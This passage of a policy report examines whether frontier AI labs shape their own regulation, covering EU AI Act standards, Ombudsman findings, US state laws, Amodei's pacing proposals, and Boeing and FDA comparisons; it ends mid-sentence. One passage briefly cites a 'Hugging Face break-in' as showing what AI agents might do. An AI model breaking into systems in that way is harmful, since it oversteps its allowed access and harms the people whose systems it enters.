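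But some of the less wealthy participants hold important posts. Small Business Standards, one of the four publicly funded organisations, leads the working group on quality and risk management, according to the European Commission. ETUC, the trade unions' confederation, leads the inclusiveness group. Civil society members told the campaigners that their own contributions had improved the drafts.

### The fight over ISO 42001

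When JTC 21 started work on quality management, there was already an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an expert who served on both the international and European committees as saying there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the AI Act.

The trouble was that the international standard is about managing risks to the organisation itself, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants. The risk under the Act is the harm to those applicants, but a company following the standard might treat the problem mainly as a risk of lawsuits and lost customers, and weigh it against the money the software saves.

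The Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for this part of the Act. The committee went through it line by line and changed what didn't fit, producing EN 18286. In the best-documented dispute in JTC 21, then, large companies made a specific request and were refused, even though industry was well represented. Some of their wording may have survived, and comparing the two standards would show how much.

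The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some people the campaigners interviewed suspected that big technology companies wanted delay. The EU has since postponed many of the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, mainly because the standards were late, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. This benefited companies that would have had to comply in August 2026. But committees that work by consensus are often slow, and there is no evidence that anyone stalled to postpone the law.

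The Commission had originally proposed that the countdown to these duties would begin only once it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were right to, because the Commission's proposal could have let companies on the committee delay their own legal duties, at least for a while, by continuing to argue.

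### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began when an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The stone was supposed to meet a harmonised standard. The court held that such a standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, partly because the Commission controls the process and must subject it to "detailed monitoring".

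In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of some harmonised standards, including several for toys. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright. Kroet reported that the judges overturned the refusal and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. People should be able to read the law without paying a private association for it.

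Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they did so. She thought that position was hard to reconcile with the rulings. She also asked for a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

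The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it did monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, where they could attend meetings and explain the law but had no vote and did not write the text. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems. The Commission would also assess the finished standards itself, although it sometimes hires consultants for this.

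When asked, the European Commission had no list of the experts' employers. The standards committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission held no documents showing their other affiliations. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on whether different groups are properly represented. Without knowing who employs the experts, the Commission can't easily check those reports.

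The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and the committee needs their expertise. This is a good reason to allow people with a commercial interest, but not to keep their employers secret, since requiring Microsoft's experts to say they worked for Microsoft would exclude nobody. The Commission was also concerned that disclosure might affect the standards bodies' business model.

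On 30 April 2026 Anjinho wrote again to ask for a meeting. The European Ombudsman's letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, said that the reply had clarified a lot but that important issues about transparency remained. The court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public also has a right to see minutes and lists of participants. The Commission held that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. If the Commission is right, outsiders have a right to the text only after the arguments about it have ended, apart from what they learn in the enquiry. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the process, refers readers to their national bodies for details because projects in progress are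 confidential.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), states that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced the outcome under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which mentions this request but not the finding in the Commission's favour.

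The decision is evidence against the strongest claims of capture because it found that the Commission's review is a real check, and the ISO 42001 dispute supports that finding. But the Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements, and several quite different standards might meet them. For example, one might require hiring software to be tested for bias against five groups of applicants and another against ten. If the Act allowed both, the committee would choose between them, and the public would not know who had argued for testing only five groups.

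### From company policies to public rules

Frontier labs have also shaped rules outside standards committees, by writing safety policies that governments later used as templates. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger protections as its models became more dangerous. The evaluator now called METR had helped develop the idea. Less than six weeks later, the British government published a guide to safety practices for the summit at Bletchley Park, and the first practice it described was "responsible capability scaling".

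OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. In the Seoul pledges, companies promised to define in their frameworks the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments where appropriate.

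The EU's code of practice then required signatories with the most advanced models to have a safety framework. They must define levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks. In under three years, a policy that one company had adopted voluntarily became a legal requirement for others.

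This is better evidence of influence than most of the lobbying record, because the order of events is public and the later documents use the same ideas, including the thresholds. It is also a different kind of influence, since Anthropic's policy was on its website and could be copied without a private meeting. METR's part in it means that the template did not come from the labs alone.

The part that governments copied most faithfully also suits the companies best, because the rules require a lab to have thresholds but mostly let it decide where to set them. A lab can also revise its framework, and a legal duty to follow that framework constrains the lab much less if it can rewrite it when a competitor moves first. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

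To show capture, a critic would have to name a better rule that governments would otherwise have chosen. The best candidate is SB 1047, the Californian bill that much of the industry fought in 2024. It too relied on safety plans that developers wrote themselves, but it would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let courts judge companies on more than their own promises. The governor vetoed the bill, and later laws omitted that requirement. The industry's opposition may well have contributed, though the governor also had his own reasons. A duty to publish a framework is still better for the public than no rule, because outsiders can read a company's promises and complain when it breaks them.

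### The Frontier Model Forum and the NIST consortium

Companies also agree among themselves on what counts as good practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a commitment to safety and contribute to the forum's work. A university can't join, and neither can a start-up that adapts other companies' models. The forum publishes reports on how to carry out safety frameworks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

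Industry associations normally admit only their own industry, and sharing warnings about a dangerous flaw is useful. The forum becomes more important when a law refers to what the industry agrees on. California's law calls for developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices" as well as national and international standards. Half a dozen companies could write down a practice they already follow, call it the consensus, and cite it to show that they are behaving responsibly. The law doesn't oblige anyone to accept that description, but regulators will have few other documents to compare it with until formal standards exist.

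The NIST AI Consortium, which is still running, is far more open, and its founding members included universities and civil society groups. Its "zero drafts" could give a wider range of people a say before a private standards body takes over the text. But NIST can't make that body keep what they wrote, so participants who can't afford to take part in its committee may see their work undone.

The government has also changed the consortium's terms. WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills listed in its new agreement for members, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The labs had no obvious reason to ask for this, and it closely matched the new administration's politics, so officials probably set the agenda in this case.

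### Did practice have to come first?

Defenders of the labs' role can say that a standard has to describe something people know how to do. In 2023 only a few companies had trained a frontier model, and hardly anyone else had tested one thoroughly. If officials had written thresholds from scratch, they might have required tests that didn't work or measured the wrong thing. Copying the labs' first attempts was quicker and gave critics something specific to criticise.

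This convincingly explains why the labs wrote the first drafts. But ISO 42001 suggests that a law based on existing practice can take on the wrong purpose. The standard was a reasonable guide to how a company should manage its own risks, and the Commission had to notice that the Act had a different purpose. A lab's safety framework could have a similar fault. It may be a good guide for a company that wants to keep releasing models, while the public might want to know when the company should stop.

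The argument is also weaker than it was, because METR, UK AISI and CAISI now have enough experience testing frontier models to propose their own thresholds, or at least to say which of the labs' thresholds are too high. But some of what they have learned is confidential, and a standards committee would need the labs' permission to see it.

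## Do AI safety rules protect large labs from smaller rivals?

A law that copies what Anthropic or Google DeepMind already does costs those companies very little. A new competitor might have to write a safety framework, hire testers and pay an auditor before selling anything. Some critics therefore suspect that large labs ask for licences, tests and audits because they can afford them and smaller firms can't. This suspicion fits Stigler's view that powerful industries would use regulation to keep newcomers out.

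David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, argued that Dario Amodei's latest proposals for legislation would protect large labs from smaller rivals. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He also argued that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

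The commentator Erick Erickson had made a fuller version of the argument in September, in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He wrote that if Congress creates an approval process based on model size, Anthropic will get through it and start-ups won't. He expected the agency's expert advisers to come from non-profits that Anthropic's investors fund, and METR to be the evaluator. Start-ups would still have to pay even if the labs were entirely sincere about safety.

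### What a fixed cost does

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $2 million a year on tests, paperwork and an outside audit. That is 20 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.02 percent for a lab that earns $10 billion. The smaller firm might have to lay off engineers or sell itself to a larger company.

If the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm pays nothing and the large lab still pays $2 million. A company just above the threshold bears the heaviest burden, at 0.4 percent of its revenue. That is 20 times the large lab's rate, but it would hardly drive a company of that size out of business. The annual cost would have to reach $25 million to take even 5 percent of its revenue.

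So a safety law can be expensive without protecting the largest labs from start-ups, as long as start-ups don't have to follow it. Sacks is right about fixed costs in general, but whether his point applies to a particular law depends on that law's definitions.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three put most of the duties on the largest developers.

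| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Who has the most duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; send risk assessments to the state | Publish a safety framework; send confidential risk summaries to the state every quarter | Have a safety framework; undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |
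| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | Reports required |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Californian law on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law separately classes those with more than $500 million in annual revenue as "large frontier developers". They must update their safety frameworks every year and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen (2025). The law is about catastrophic risks, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring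 more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

Frontier developers below the revenue line still have to publish a report on each model with its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on its use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company that wants customers would probably publish most of this anyway. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists has no duties under the law because it has not trained a frontier model.

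New York's law was tougher at first, including on some smaller companies. According to JD Supra, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it only after legislators had agreed to change it.

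The final version of the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes much of its text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that legislators replaced the computing-cost test with the $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties. A start-up that had spent $150 million on computing power and earned $20 million would have had the full set of duties under the first version, but has only the lighter ones under the final version.

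The amendments therefore removed a possible entry barrier, but they also helped the largest labs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour.

Under a revenue test, a lab that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold almost nothing would escape the heavier duties, even if its models were as dangerous as OpenAI's. The first New York bill would have covered such a lab.

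Illinois went further than the other two states. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit is the kind of fixed cost that Sacks and Erickson have in mind, but small firms don't have to buy one. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required similar audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to let enough auditors set up in business, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators dropped the audits from the final law.

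Even some sceptics of regulation accept this general approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the three laws and called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Costs that reach smaller firms anyway

A small developer that is exempt from safety rules may still have to follow them to win the best customers, which would make the exemption less valuable. Suppose a hospital chain buys AI models from OpenAI and from a start-up, and its lawyers use the same checklist for both. OpenAI can hand over the safety framework and audit report that the law requires it to produce. The start-up has neither, so it must pay for an audit or lose the sale. It is unclear how often this happens, and some buyers will accept a cheaper review of a less powerful model.

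Lawmakers could also lower the thresholds. In October 2026 Sacks wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

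Sacks has a point about "eventually". If the price of computing power halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years. A threshold based only on computing power would then cover much smaller companies, even if legislators never lowered it. Adding a revenue test would prevent most of this.

A threshold that always exempted start-ups would miss some dangerous models. A model that a start-up can afford to train in 2032 may be as useful to a terrorist as today's best models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Someone who shares that worry will want the rules to cover start-ups at some point, for reasons unrelated to protecting Anthropic.

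It matters who drafts the definitions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic staff had turned the company's ideas into legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it. He had not read the text and said the team had gone beyond its task. It isn't clear whether this was the draft Sacks had seen. The drafting looks less like a scheme because the offices requested it, but few start-ups get the same chance to draft a bill that covers their competitors.

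California also has design choices left to make as it puts its own law, SB 53, into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, lists which companies to cover as one of these choices. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone slanted the report, but a small developer might understandably want its own people involved in such discussions.

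Open-weight developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, or see what they do with it. Rules that require developers to monitor users or shut down a dangerous model are therefore much harder for them to follow than for companies that run their models on their own servers. Publishing a safety framework is about equally easy for both.

Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose, because its open models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But Meta can easily afford an audit, so if a new law hurt it, the cause would mainly be the way it releases models. A small open-weight developer could be hurt both by the way it releases models and by fixed costs such as audits. The greatest danger for such developers is probably a government power to block releases, because officials would have good reason to be more cautious about a release that nobody can undo.

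### Amodei's proposals

The argument intensified sharply on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that AI was improving too fast because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed what a more capable group of AI agents might do. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China.

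Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. The agreement is striking because these companies compete fiercely, but it does not show whether a slowdown would benefit the public, the leading labs, or both.

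On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026) describes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. Officials could block its release or its use inside the company.
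3. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
5. The government would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three are the kind of fixed cost that Sacks describes, and how much they would hurt small rivals depends on how Congress defines a frontier company. The waiting period would mostly slow the leaders. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders had to wait 60 to 90 days and the followers didn't, the followers could close as much as half to three-quarters of that gap. They would close less of it if the leaders made progress with their older models while waiting. A lab that only wanted to keep its lead would be unwise to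 ask for this. The fifth principle is harder to judge, because a limit on the whole industry could also stop followers from catching up.

Amodei's main reply to people who say the labs should simply slow down is that one careless company could still endanger everyone. Stanton reports that he doesn't think anyone should rely on self-regulation alone. Amodei also pointed to steps Anthropic had taken without a law, such as delaying the training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on better ones. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Reuters observed that this is far less than Amodei wants the law to require. A company that waited 90 days by itself would fall further behind, which is Amodei's argument for a law, but it also means that Anthropic's voluntary steps have held it back much less than the law would.

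The second essay also answered a complaint about liability. In September, Sacks had accused the labs of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, under which people can sue a company whose product harms them. Erickson thought Anthropic preferred audits because liability rises with the harm a product does. Amodei now says that following an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A lab trying to use a few audits to avoid lawsuits would have asked for the opposite on both points. But letting states go further creates work, and a large legal department can handle a dozen state laws much more easily than a start-up can.

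Liability alone would not solve the problem, even if it is easier on small firms. A start-up worth $20 million that caused $1 billion in damage could pay at most 2 percent of it, and its victims would bear most of the cost. The start-up would therefore have less reason to be careful than a large lab with more to lose.

### Whose interests are at stake

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. The sale proves little about the safety proposals, since a company can sell shares and still want strict rules, but it's fair to ask why the leading company wants everyone to slow down.

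Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay. Investors evidently didn't expect the proposals to ruin the company. The rise alone doesn't show whether they thought rules would keep out competitors, were relieved that Anthropic was taking more care, or were reacting to something else.

Some of the critics have commercial interests too. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups that would gain from a law exempting small companies. Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund the super PACs that want lighter regulation, also invests in start-ups. Meta, which Erickson presents as a victim, is one of the richest companies in the world. The dispute between "the labs" and "the public" is therefore partly a dispute between two groups of investors, though this does not refute the argument about fixed costs, which anyone can check with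 simple arithmetic.

### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to compete less, such as agreements to limit production. Labs that agreed on how fast to improve their models might break it. In his September essay, Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they would need government support. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

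The fear is reasonable. Suppose three labs each release four models a year, at $1 billion each, because they are afraid of falling behind. If they agree to release two a year, each lab saves $2 billion and customers wait six months for an improvement instead of three. Their executives would also have a regular reason to meet, and might start to discuss prices. The extra time might prevent a disaster, which would make the wait well worth it. But the labs would save money either way, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the slowdown is necessary.

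A private agreement among leading labs to slow down would be a poor way to keep out small rivals. Companies that hadn't signed could carry on and catch up, as usually happens when a cartel holds back production. The agreement would protect the leaders from newcomers only if the government made everyone else slow down too.

Sacks's advice raises the same legal problem. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust lawyers worry about agreements between competitors. Each lab could lawfully slow down by itself, but would risk losing its customers to the others.

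A law that set the pace would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. Amodei's November principles mostly take this approach. The companies could still try to influence the law, and American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for something that would hurt their rivals. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of coordinated slowdowns but considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. That distinction seems sensible, because outsiders can check the purpose of a delay that ends when a model passes its tests, while a general agreement to go slower could continue for as long as it suited the companies.

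### Avoiding rules altogether

Large labs might gain more from no binding rules than from strict ones. Testing agreements, public promises and visits from evaluators could persuade politicians that they don't need to legislate. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Sacks said much the same in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). By early December, the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

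Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objected that banks take supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties, whereas METR can only publish a report. The November principles would partly address this objection by giving officials the power to block a model, but so far only the evaluators are in place.

Others think even the full plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and many years of slowdown under an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would presumably see a law based on Amodei's principles as permission to continue AI research, while Sacks thinks the same principles would protect the largest companies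 from competition.

The state laws fit the first of these worries better than the second. If the labs had used the laws to shut out competitors, we would expect the laws to require licences and impose expensive duties on start-ups, and the labs to have promoted the bills. None of the three states requires a licence, and the largest companies have the most duties. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 (2025) names three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's sources. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing service that could help researchers who can't afford their own.

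The rules did become weaker during the legislative process. California dropped the audits, and New York cut the fines. New York also postponed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states mostly require large labs to write down and publish what they do, which several had already promised to do voluntarily. Illinois is the exception because it will make large labs pay for outside audits.

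Weak laws don't prove that the labs weakened them. Hochul gave a plausible reason for wanting clearer rules, and California may have lacked enough competent auditors. To show corrosive capture, a critic would need evidence that the labs asked for these changes and that the earlier versions would have served the public better. The earlier New York bill is a useful but difficult comparison because it had higher fines for large labs and more duties for some small ones.

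Sacks's prediction would become much more plausible if Congress passed a law that included the power to block models, set the threshold at 10^25 operations and left out a revenue test.

### Little evidence on costs so far

No published study appears to have measured how these laws affect the number of new AI developers, investment in them or their spending on compliance. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the other two haven't taken effect. Nobody can settle the dispute with data yet, so anyone who confidently claims that safety laws are putting start-ups out of business, or that the laws cost nothing, is guessing.

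As a rough comparison, the hypothetical $2 million bill would add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run. This supports the expert who told Wei and colleagues that legal barriers hardly matter at that scale. Computing power and staff probably keep out far more would-be frontier labs than any state law does. But for a firm that builds small models cheaply, $2 million could be the largest bill of the year.

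Better evidence will be hard to get. Researchers would normally compare companies just below the $500 million line with those just above it, but very few companies train frontier models, and perhaps none are close to the line. The Illinois audits should at least provide real prices from 2028, if the companies or their auditors disclose them.

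## What happened when other industries shared oversight with government?

AI testing agreements and state AI laws are too new for anyone to know their long-run results. But American aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear power operators have shared safety work with the government for decades, and investigators have had time to study what happened.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

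Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA has far too few engineers to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. It used to appoint and supervise these employees itself. Under a programme it created in 2005, the manufacturer picks them and they report to company managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

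The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how flight-control software called MCAS forced the nose down in both crashes. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the plane's angle, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. On the flight that crashed in October 2018, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

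The FAA knew much less about MCAS than Boeing did. Boeing had changed the software during development so that it could move the tail stabiliser about four times as far, and key FAA engineers didn't know. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also had a lot of money at stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

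The committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months on the investigation and blamed the FAA's poor oversight on "regulatory capture". Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a separate investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also criticised the FAA's relationship with Boeing. Its staff found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

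The best alternative explanation to capture is that the FAA didn't understand the 737 MAX. According to Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weak guidance led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was also short of engineers. Others blamed the airlines. The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same Lion Air plane and landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit told them how to cut power to the stabiliser. Better training or maintenance might have saved some lives, but three of the four pilots in the two crashes had flown 737s for more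 than 4,000 hours.

The FAA's ignorance does not rule out capture, because Boeing helped keep it ignorant. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for what the FAA did after the first crash. Its own analysis suggested that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Officials may have been protecting Boeing's business, or they may have overestimated how much the warning would help. The evidence is strong that Boeing's influence harmed the public, but weaker that FAA officials knowingly put the company first.

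Delegation alone can't explain the crashes either, since U.S. airlines had an excellent safety record for years under the same system. Congress therefore kept delegation but tightened it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks to do delegated work, and forbids managers from interfering with that work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the agency must check their assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about those systems. The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 report, according to Reuters (Shepardson, 2021).

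These changes did not solve Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, but the FAA was responsible for overseeing both.

AI testing differs from aircraft certification in who does the checking. CAISI's testers work for the government and run their own attacks on the models, and METR's staff work for METR even when they sit in Anthropic's offices. At Boeing, the people checking the plane for the FAA depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. An AI law that let labs certify their own models through employees they chose would be much closer to the Boeing arrangement than anything CAISI does now.

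### Drug companies' fees and deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that it took too long, and patients with diseases such as AIDS had good reason to want faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply for approval, whether or not it approves the drug. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and in return promised to decide most applications by a deadline.

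The FDA aimed to review 90 percent of applications by the deadline, which was six months for "priority" drugs, those that offer a big improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months (later ten) for others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs.

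The fees gave the FDA a reason to hurry, because missing too many deadlines risked losing it tens of millions of dollars for staff, while a safety problem might take years to appear. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this affected the agency's decisions. Daniel Carpenter also co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the source of the strict test for capture. The 2012 paper first looked at when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the new deadlines, a priority drug still waiting for approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth, a surge that did not occur before the deadlines.

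Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs from the deadline era to see which ones had safety problems. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Multiplying the odds by 3.27 would raise a 5 percent risk to about 15 percent. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. They suspected that the rush cut short the final discussions about labels and how to manage risks.

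The FDA had already challenged an earlier version of this research, which Carpenter published with two other researchers in March 2008. They found serious safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent of the rest. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA could not reproduce these numbers, and an FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline.

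Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The revised rates were 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent for 226 others. These rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change the result a lot. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently, since the revised figures put only 28 percent of drugs near the deadline, not a "vast majority".

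The dispute continued after the 2012 paper. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they considered errors in its data, added other possible causes and found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Later studies also disagreed:

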